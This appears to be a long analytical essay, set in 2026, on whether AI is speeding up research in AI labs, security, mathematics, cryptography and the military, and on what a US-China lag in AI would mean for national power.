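OpenAI gives no overall multiplier, but its figures allow two rough guesses. If the two-to-four-hour tasks were typical of all research, and the 46% that agents complete took researchers no time, each researcher would get through 1.85 times as much work. The second guess uses a survey in which the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents. If sixty people with agents are worth a hundred without, agents multiply research labour by about 1.7. In the growth model, which allows for duplicated work, that increase makes progress about 1.5 times faster.

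Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gets a somewhat higher figure for Anthropic. The company reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Kwa argues that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. None of these estimates is very reliable, but all are much closer to a factor of two than a factor of ten.

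In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both could be right if progress would otherwise have slowed and AI's help kept it steady. But the October finding is based on measurements, while The News International's report of the interview includes none.

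### The bend in OpenAI's training curve

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began falling much faster in early 2026. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). METR's analysts fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models, all tested on OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give four to ten times, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

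The sevenfold figure for OpenAI compares recent progress with a period when pretraining had stalled, so it does not show that the company's research now runs seven times faster. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. This is a guess, but it fits Anthropic's record, where loss had kept falling before 2026 and the bend is less clear.

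Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on this stage. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that models anyone can download would still have improved about half as fast as they did if their loss had stayed the same.

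Broader measures of ability show no acceleration in early 2026, though they did speed up once before. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. That speed-up began at about the time companies started training models to reason at length, when coding agents were still too weak to have caused it. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, notes that Anthropic's models had their own twofold speed-up in late 2025. It closely resembles OpenAI's speed-up of 2024, so it may come from the same change in training, made a year later, rather than from coding agents, to which many people attribute it.

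### Where a computer can check the answer

To see whether AI has sped up discovery elsewhere, Cunningham and Rush (2026), in *How much has discovery accelerated?*, looked for a change of slope around January 2026 in public records from three areas. The sharpest rise was in security flaws found in software. Scaling their counts up to a full year gives these rates:

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Pace compared with 2025 |
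|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encrypts internet connections) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| cURL (transfers data) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| Firefox (web browser) | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

A tenfold speed-up has already happened in one narrow part of one field, the search for security flaws. The value of the discoveries has grown less than their number. Serious flaws generally rose more slowly than minor ones. In the first half of 2026, disclosures rose 45%, but the number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited rose only 10%. Cunningham and Rush add that people may simply be spending far more money on the search.

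AI's effect on mathematics was harder to judge in August, when it had helped to settle three problems from well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture, for which it helped find a counterexample. The evidence became much clearer in the autumn. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859, followed in November. By early December, Techkoll had reported that an OpenAI model had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a well-known question about the shape of four-dimensional spheres.

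Theoretical computer scientists had a similar shock in October, when Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which they simplified and strengthened. One of the two problems, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Researchers had long assumed that the time needed must grow roughly with the square of the list's length, and had built many other results on this assumption. The new method disproved this by lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. For a list of a billion numbers, this saves less than 2% of the steps even if the method is otherwise as fast, so no program will run noticeably faster because of it.

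The records closest to engineering show no such change. Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in any of seven measures of algorithmic efficiency, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware and the time needed to train a small language model. They find this puzzling because AI companies have announced so many successes. One possible reason is that companies keep their best methods secret, in which case public data understate the acceleration in the area that matters most for a feedback loop.

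Paper counts are more encouraging. Combinatorics submissions to the main mathematics preprint server roughly doubled between January and July 2026. But *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that papers on the same server don't seem to contain more theorems, tables or figures than before. Errors in theorems have not become rarer since 2022 either.

### Laboratories and clinics

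The evidence on how much AI has sped up research is poor in sciences that depend on physical experiments. Scientists mostly judge work in chemistry or biology by its quality, and Cunningham and Rush point out that progress can be measured with a single number mainly where answers are easy to check.

The best-known estimate of AI's effect on laboratory science is no longer credible evidence. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that materials scientists with AI help discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. MIT later reviewed the paper and concluded that it should be withdrawn from public discourse, as a commenter on *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* pointed out.

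A randomised trial from 2025 provides more trustworthy evidence, though on a narrower question. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes 153 beginners who attempted a series of laboratory tasks, one group with AI models and the other with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with 7% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Because the trial tested beginners using models that are now old, it is weak evidence about experts using 2026 models. It does suggest that people need more than good advice to do laboratory work.

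Rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease, is a promising case from medicine. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule, and says it had a candidate after about 18 months. In a trial of 71 patients that Zuojun Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, those on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity over twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The groups were small, and the drug still needs larger trials. AI shortened the design work but not the twelve-week trial.

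### The codes that protect secrets

Fast progress has most plainly become a matter of state security in cryptography, the mathematics of secure communication. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published by Anthropic on 28 July 2026, reports that one researcher working with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that was a candidate for a US standard. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit removed halves an attacker's work, so a reduction from 128 bits to 64 would make an attack billions of billions of times easier. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and the model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing to find the attack. Nobody had yet deployed HAWK, so no secrets were exposed. Its designers withdrew it the next day.

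*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three companies told the US government they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics that underlies encryption. They had not broken encryption in current use, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

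The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency (Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). It is not clear whether every company complied.

On 2 December the NSA described the encryption flaws discovered by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. A joint statement issued the same day by the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

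The two companies responded on 5 December with a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the official US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers, were unaffected. They had planned to move their own systems to those standards several years from now, but will do so in the first half of 2027 instead. They have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods, but they did not announce a pause.

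This secrecy is sensible, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell how large the discovery is. They do know that two rival companies reached such results independently within months of each other, so a third could probably do so too. The companies themselves point out that American labs are not the only ones. Cryptography is unusual, though, because a new attack on a code is useful as soon as someone can run it.

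### Prediction without understanding

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for debunking inflated claims about AI, doubt that such episodes add up to a general acceleration. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their large effects because people and organisations adapt slowly. *Could AI slow science?*, their essay from the same year, argues that the number of scientific papers has grown enormously over the past century without a matching rise in progress, and that AI may widen the gap. Astronomers who believed that the sun went round the earth could predict the planets' positions quite well by adding circles to their model. A machine that made better predictions might have kept them attached to the wrong theory for longer.

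Brand's findings are much what Kapoor and Narayanan would have predicted, with more papers and no visible gain in what each contains. The puzzling lack of change in algorithms also supports their view. The results in mathematics count against it. A computer-checked proof is more than a good prediction, and AI systems have now settled questions that generations of mathematicians could not. Kapoor and Narayanan can fairly reply that people may struggle to understand so many proofs, and that a solved problem is worth less to science if nobody learns from it.

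Their objection matters more for a century of progress than for the balance of power. A century's worth of technology would probably need new theories, as the transistor needed quantum mechanics. But a navy can use software to find submarines without being able to explain how it works, though the software may fail without warning when conditions change.

### Forecasts and how they have fared

For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in April and May when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, said 2047. Those dates are late for anyone who expects a compressed century to begin in the 2030s. But the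 milestone is very demanding, and AI could take over most research while still falling short of the best lawyers or diplomats.

Most forecasters have also underestimated AI progress recently. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts were closer but still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

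This record is a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but how much earlier is hard to say because 18 months is a short period and everyone's errors had the same cause. The forecasts were also about test scores and sales, and someone could have predicted both perfectly without knowing whether drug development would speed up. Acceleration is also hard to define. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute carefully worded a question about a threefold speed-up in AI progress for their pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), but some participants still seem to have read it differently.

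### How far this is from tenfold

Nothing measured so far comes near a tenfold speed-up of technology in general. If a tenth of all fields already ran ten times faster and the rest had not changed, the average speed-up would be 1.9-fold. For the average to reach tenfold, the fast tenth would have to run 91 times faster. The actual figures are probably lower, since finding software flaws is much less than a tenth of technology and the AI companies seem to have sped up their own research perhaps twofold.

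The forecast is about what happens once AI can do nearly all of the work. These numbers don't refute it, because the agents tested so far finish only half of the short tasks and do almost no planning. AI's effect on the overall pace of research could grow quickly as the last human bottlenecks are removed. The 2026 results in mathematics make it much harder to argue that AI will never do nearly all of the work in fields that need only thought.

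Evidence for the forecast's claims about physical technology would have to come from measures such as battery costs, alloy strength and drug approval times. Cunningham and Rush use the Santa Fe Performance Curve Database as a baseline from before modern AI. It tracks the costs of 66 technologies, but its data end in 2013. Until someone updates such records, a general acceleration could be well under way before anyone could demonstrate it, but governments are already dealing with uneven acceleration in software security and codes.

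## From new inventions to military and economic power

Unlike a new attack on a code, most inventions need much more work before they make a country stronger. Engineers have to turn the discovery into a design and test it, factories have to produce it in quantity, and soldiers have to learn to use it. Commanders also need doctrine, an agreed way of fighting with the new equipment. Faster research shortens only some of these steps. If a weapon takes twelve years to reach the troops and design takes four of those years, making design ten times faster cuts the total to 8.4 years.

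AI could help at every stage, though some of the work would probably stay slow:

| Stage | What AI could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Theory, simulation, the search for candidates | Experiments on real materials |
| Design | Drawings, software, comparing alternatives | Agreeing on what the weapon is for |
| Testing | Simulated trials, analysis of results | Trials at sea or in bad weather |
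| Production | Planning production lines and supplies | Building factories and making parts |
| Training | Simulators, individual teaching | Exercises by whole units |
| Doctrine | War games, study of past battles | Persuading commanders to change their habits |

### Twelve years or a few weeks

The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for the US Congress, covers 75 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes. The 43 that have produced a first usable capability took eleven years on average, and 17 that are still unfinished are expected to take more than twelve. These figures understate the full time from scientific discovery to widespread use, because they count from the start of the programme, usually long after the discovery, and stop when the first units can operate the weapon.

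Twelve years is longer than physically necessary, though. GAO blames much of the delay on faulty software, immature technology and requirements that officials set years in advance. The Navy cut its Constellation frigate programme from 20 ships to two after years without a stable design. Stabilising a design is largely intellectual work, so AI might well have helped.

Faster invention could lead more programmes to start with technologies that aren't ready. Since 2018, 18 of the 40 programmes on a fast track meant to last five years have started with several such technologies. If laboratories produced new ideas ten times as fast, programme managers would have ten times as many unfinished ones that they might be tempted to use.

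Ukraine's drone makers take some products from prototype to the front line within weeks, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In 2022 seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year. By 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million small drones that a pilot steers through a camera, the Australian Army Research Centre reports, a 900-fold increase. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) count eight phases of drone development in four years of war in *Mapping the MilTech War*.

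A small drone is much easier to build than a frigate, so the comparison exaggerates what a change of method can do. The Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed attack drone, is a better test because Russian engineers changed different parts of the same weapon at very different speeds. *From Shahed to Geran*, a 2026 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), dates these changes from wreckage and intelligence reports. Navigation antennas with more elements resist jamming better. The Geran had a Chinese antenna with eight elements by January 2025, one with 16 by March, and a rearranged version three months later.

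The jet engine took far longer. An Iranian jet-powered model appeared over Ukraine in January 2024, and Russia began setting up its own production line about a year later. The old airframe was too weak for the new speed, so Russia had to redesign it and reorganise its factories. The new models arrived in 2026. AI might have spotted the weak airframe in an afternoon, but it would have saved less of the time spent on retooling.

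This quick work did not give Russia a lasting advantage either. Ukraine's interception rate rose from 77% in February 2024 to 97% in May, and a Ukrainian Air Force official said in early 2026 that jamming could still stop nearly half the drones in some night attacks. At the front, drones that trail a fibre-optic cable appeared in 2024, and jamming does not work against them. If two rivals both speed up, most of the extra speed may go into cancelling out each other's improvements.

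### Why armies are slow to absorb inventions

The argument for long delays is mostly about organisations. Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, supposes that AGI works out how to make drone swarms fight superbly. People would still have to build the factories, set up production and make "a thousand tiny policy decisions", then thousands more to turn the drones into a working part of an army. The people making these decisions want different things, and each knows things the others don't. Fearon thinks these limits are as strict as the speed of light. He cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining people's preferences can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

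Peacetime armed forces often behave as though he were right. The US services are overhauling their rules to deliver weapons faster, but GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on 3 December 2026, found them hesitant to give the managers in charge full power to make trade-offs. The Army has worked on augmented-reality headsets for soldiers for eight years, in three separate efforts. GAO reported in June that it had thousands of the headsets but still no operational capability.

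Still, the comparison with physics is too strong. Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect way of combining preferences, but it sets no minimum time for reaching an imperfect decision. Ukraine's drone companies and the soldiers they supply must have made thousands of small decisions too, but they made them quickly because they worked in parallel and were at war.

Danzig's remark about the guest with a wired jaw is about the same difficulty. Another expert Pruet and colleagues interviewed thought that officials had enough information about AI but no "visceral belief" in it. They won't gain that belief from more reports, though they might from losing a battle.

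The political scientist Michael Horowitz offers a more precise theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it requires and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. Expensive innovations favour rich states. Innovations that demand a lot of reorganisation favour forces that experiment readily, and old, successful forces often struggle with them. Britain's navy pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the American and Japanese navies went further in building their fleets around it. On this theory, cheap AI-guided drones should spread quickly, and countries willing to break up existing units and disrupt careers should gain the most from them.

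Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that national power depends more on spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries than on inventing it first. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding says this was because the United States trained many ordinary mechanical engineers, who carried new machine tools and methods into one industry after another.

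AGI might weaken Ding's argument, because it would supply skilled labour. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects AGI to spread more like an influx of skilled workers than like cars or trains, which spread slowly. Binder adds that a few years of delay hardly matter when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair when asking whether the world economy will eventually be transformed, but a few years' difference between two countries could matter a great deal to the balance of power.

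### Factories that build factories

The argument for short delays is that AI could end the shortage of workers as well as researchers. Today a country that doubled its stock of machine tools would gain little, because it would have nobody to run the additional ones. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. If robots could do the work in mines, in foundries and on building sites, a factory could make everything needed for a second factory, and those two could equip two more, in a process called the industrial explosion.

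MacAskill and Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, think output could then double every few years or even every few months. At its fastest, they think, growth could double output in days or weeks, because some living things copy themselves that fast. Doubling times this short would require technology that nobody has built. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and MacAskill discuss three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce without them, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom.

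Binder's estimate is about one year, and it needs no new technology beyond AI and robots able to replace workers. It uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Together with figures on the equipment each industry owns, they make it possible to calculate how fast the whole stock of machinery could reproduce itself. The detailed version, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), adds the obstacles one at a time. Converted into doubling times, its results are:

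| What the calculation includes | Years to double, today's working hours | Years to double, plants staffed round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Plus construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Plus household consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Consumption makes by far the largest difference. A government fighting for survival might reinvest nearly everything, but one that let people consume the new wealth would be closer to the bottom row.

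Small differences in doubling time have huge effects. If output starts at 1, it grows like this:

| Years | Doubling every two years | Doubling every year | Doubling every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 256 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 8 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 32 | 1,048,576 |

Present methods could not achieve the three-month doubling time in the last column. Even with free labour and every plant running nonstop, the American industries in Binder's tables would take six months to double. Doubling in three months would require new kinds of production, so the technology explosion would have to come first.

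The initial size of self-reproducing industry also matters. If it begins at 1% of the economy and doubles every year, after five years it will be only about a third of the size of today's economy. Binder expects total output to take several years to double at first, and electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two. So even the slowest column is probably too fast for the first five years after AGI.

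A shortage of robot parts could cause further delays. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Each robot needs 20 to 40 reducers, precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, and the current supply of these would limit production to about 500,000 robots a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

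Binder expects tens of millions within a few years. The difference may arise partly because input-output tables lump thousands of products together, so a shortage of one kind of gear doesn't show up in them. But Denain and Rivière assume that humans run the factories, and they leave out robots that help build robots, so their figures are a better guide to the first three years than to the next ten. Those figures would still mean a great change, since ten million capable robots working day and night would put in as many hours as 44 million full-time workers.

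The speed also has some precedent, at least in single products. During the Second World War, annual growth in American fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. But building a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing took four years, even with the government paying.

### Whether China or the United States would grow faster

The United States leads in computing, while China is much better placed to make physical things in large numbers. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that America had more than five million AI chips in February 2026. If these were all current models, the central estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* implies that they could do the thinking for about 80 million full-time workers. That figure could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, but even a hundredth of it would far exceed the world's 16,000 new humanoid robots. For physical work, robot bodies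 would probably run short before chips did.

China is well placed to build robots. Denain and Rivière think a Chinese company with unlimited money could build a new robot factory in six to nine months. In most Western countries, building one takes two years or more, although an American car plant can be converted in six to ten months. The Chinese firm Unitree has about 40% of the world market for four-legged robots, and Chinese robot makers are often close to their suppliers and customers.

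The gap in drones is even wider. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 to 15 million drones this year. In December 2025, the Pentagon planned to raise military production to 300,000 by 2027. These totals include very different machines, and a hobbyist's drone must be armed before it can serve as a weapon, but they indicate how much manufacturing capacity each country could redirect.

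In the fastest-growing economy that Binder's method allows, construction and machinery make up more than a third of output and data centres only 0.5%. This favours China, but chips would still be essential because robots are useless without enough computing power to run them. America could therefore slow China's growth by denying it chips, and China could slow America's by withholding gears and motors. Supplying parts already gives China some of this power. Nearly all Ukrainian drones relied on Chinese components in the first year of the war, and about 38% still did in 2025.

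Political systems might matter too. Forethought worries that authoritarian governments could hold consumption down for longer and so shift power away from democracies. If two equal economies could each double in about ten months by reinvesting everything, and one did so while the other reinvested only half, the first would be about twice as large after two years. The American war economy of the 1940s suggests that democracies can also restrict consumption when they are frightened enough, but voters might not accept this for a peacetime race.

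The country with the best AI researchers could invent the most and still fall behind in production. Relatedly, the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, whereas automating research might not. The Shahed drone is a small example of an inventor falling behind. Iran designed it and sold Russia the right to build it in a deal worth $1.75 billion, but CSIS considers Russia to have mastered it most thoroughly. The United States and China have since made their own versions.

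Ferguson thinks China is the most obvious winner from AI and drones, though he points out that it has not fought a war since 1979 and has little battlefield data for training military AI. He includes the political and organisational ability to use new weapons among the main sources of power, and thinks it may be the most important. This ability is harder to measure than factory output, but an army can own many drones without knowing how to fight with them.

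### Power that needs few factories

New software needs little manufacturing because an army can copy it onto equipment it already has. Ukraine's Delta and Kropyva programs help soldiers combine information from drones and other sensors and send targets to units that can hit them. Kostiuk and colleagues conclude that linking weapons through software now does more for an army's speed and effectiveness than the performance of any single weapon. An AI that improved these links could make an existing force stronger within months.

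Military software can be slow to develop. The US Air Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on a new control system for its GPS satellites before its acquisition chief recommended cancelling it. GAO had found that the developers were not taking enough account of user feedback. AI can write code faster, but that would not have solved the problem unless someone had listened to the users.

Cyber operations are quicker still. Attackers need a flaw, a way into the network and some knowledge of the target system, and AI can help with all three. AI has already sped up the search for flaws more than almost any other kind of discovery. Defenders can find the same flaws and write patches, but they then have to install them on every machine, including old ones that a power station or warship cannot easily switch off.

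Planning may be the least predictable case. Pruet and colleagues describe "trap" structures, in which a move looks good to a planner that doesn't look far enough ahead. Suppose that moving an army's supplies to a new port helps for nine steps but leads to disaster at the tenth. A planner that reliably looks twelve steps ahead avoids the port, and may lure an enemy that looks only eight steps ahead into using it. A modest gain in planning depth could therefore produce a sudden jump in military power without any new weapon.

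Fearon argues that wars provide almost no data for checking an AI planner's forecasts, so a government would struggle to tell whether the planner was brilliant or badly misleading. Chess programs improve by playing millions of games against themselves under known rules, but nobody knows all the rules of a war over Taiwan. Commanders might reasonably refuse to follow a plan they couldn't understand or test.

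A country that pulled ahead in AI would probably gain an advantage in cryptography and cyber operations first, then get more out of its existing weapons, and only later build much larger forces. It might threaten its rivals in cyberspace for several years before its fleet grew.

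## How a short lag becomes a large gap in power

A country's gain from leading in AI depends on its rivals' lag, meaning how much later they reach the same technology. A six-month lag can mean almost nothing or a great deal, depending on how much the leader gets done in that time.

Suppose two states grow at the same rate *g* and one trails the other by a time *t*. The leader is then ahead by a factor of e^(*gt*), where e is about 2.72. With growth of 3% a year, a one-year lag leaves the leader 3% ahead. If capability doubles every year, *g* is about 0.69 and the same lag leaves the leader twice as strong as the follower. The follower still reaches each level of capability a year after the leader, but the leader gains much more in that year.

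| Growth of both states | Leader's advantage with a three-month lag | With a one-year lag | With a three-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | under 1% | 3% | 9% |
| 30% a year | 8% | 35% | 2.5 times |
| Doubling every year | 19% | 2 times | 8 times |
| Doubling every three months | 2 times | 16 times | 4,096 times |

The leader's advantage depends only on the growth rate *g* multiplied by the lag *t*, so faster copying can cancel out faster progress. If capability doubles every year and copying cuts the lag from a year to three months, the advantage falls from 100% to 19%. But if capability then starts doubling every three months, the advantage returns to 100%.

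The formula assumes steady growth. The leader is ahead by whatever it gained during the lag, so the gap widens when growth accelerates. If growth rises from 3% to 30% and then to 100% a year, a one-year lag puts the leader ahead by 3%, then 35%, then a factor of 2.7. A government could stay exactly one year behind and still become weaker relative to the leader. If progress levels off, as Ord expects it eventually will, the follower catches up once the lag has passed, without any special effort.

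If technology advances at ten times its past pace, a one-year lag equals a decade of ordinary progress, and a seven-month lag equals about six years. A ten-year lead is an advantage, but armies have often fought with equipment ten years older than their enemy's and have not always lost. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's growth model, a decade of ordinary progress raises the level of technology by only 13%.

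These averages can mislead if power increases in jumps. Pruet and colleagues distinguish AI that improves gradually as developers put more resources into it from AI that improves abruptly. A three-month lag means slightly worse weapons if improvement is gradual, but if AI abruptly gets better at codebreaking, the same lag could let only one side read the other's messages for three months.

### How far China trails the United States

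Most estimates from 2026 put Chinese AI models between four and nine months behind American ones. Epoch AI finds that the lag has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the Chinese model, released in June, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. On cyber tasks it matched a model only four months older. In the spring, CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind.

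The gap between American and Chinese models looks much smaller on some measures than on others. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the best models from the two countries 2.7% apart. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3% in October. Differences in test scores shrink as both sides approach full marks. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a well-known set of graduate-level science questions and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 93%, but on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 42% and 80% respectively.

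The estimated lag also depends on how it is measured. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed closed ones by four months, or eight points on Epoch AI's capability index. Yet Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has been advancing by 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points would take nearly seven months. The pseudonymous scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models at irregular intervals and rarely with equal scores. An analyst therefore has to match a Chinese model with the next better or the next worse American one, or fit smooth lines through both series.

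It isn't clear whether China is closing the gap with the United States in AI. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model in July, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it might rival the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. In September, Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) still described China as closing the gap. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found K3 significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. In November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned that the lag could reach nine months.

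All these estimates compare released models. The cryptographic weaknesses that alarmed the NSA came from models that Anthropic and OpenAI had not released, so the true lag may be longer, unless Chinese laboratories are holding back just as much. China also has more companies near the frontier. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies against dozens of strong Chinese developers, so a failure at one Chinese developer would not stop the others.

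The difference in computing power is harder to measure. The United States has millions of chips and, according to Stanford figures reported by Caixin Global, $285.9 billion of private investment in AI. China relies on a mix of imported and domestic chips of uneven quality. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that Huawei's chips were two to three times worse value than Nvidia's. He thought China could absorb the difference, because manufacturing accounts for less than a fifth of what Nvidia charges for a chip, and chips for at most 60% of the cost of a data centre. On those figures, tripling the manufacturing cost would add less than a quarter to the cost of the data centre. He also noted that in ten years China had built roughly as much electricity capacity as the entire United States has. He left open how many advanced chips Chinese factories could make, which may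 well limit China more than cost or electricity.

Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times its adversary's computing power could make discoveries decisively faster. In the growth model, ten times the research effort makes progress 5.6 times faster. The lag would then grow each year by 4.6 years of progress at the follower's pace. If experiments are the bottleneck, the advantage would be much smaller, and a country with fewer chips but more laboratories might keep up. Pruet and colleagues also propose measuring how quickly a government could redirect the nation's computers in an emergency, since having a lot of computing power is little help in a crisis if nobody can put it to military use.

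### What closes the gap and what widens it

A follower can save time by learning from the leader. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published a graph of how performance improved with more computing time. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that even this graph made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek then copied and improved on American training methods for its R1 model. Developers can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation, which is hard for a company to prevent if it sells access to its model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 does so much worse on the hardest cyber tasks. Trade also helps followers copy hardware, because a rival can buy a robot and take it apart.

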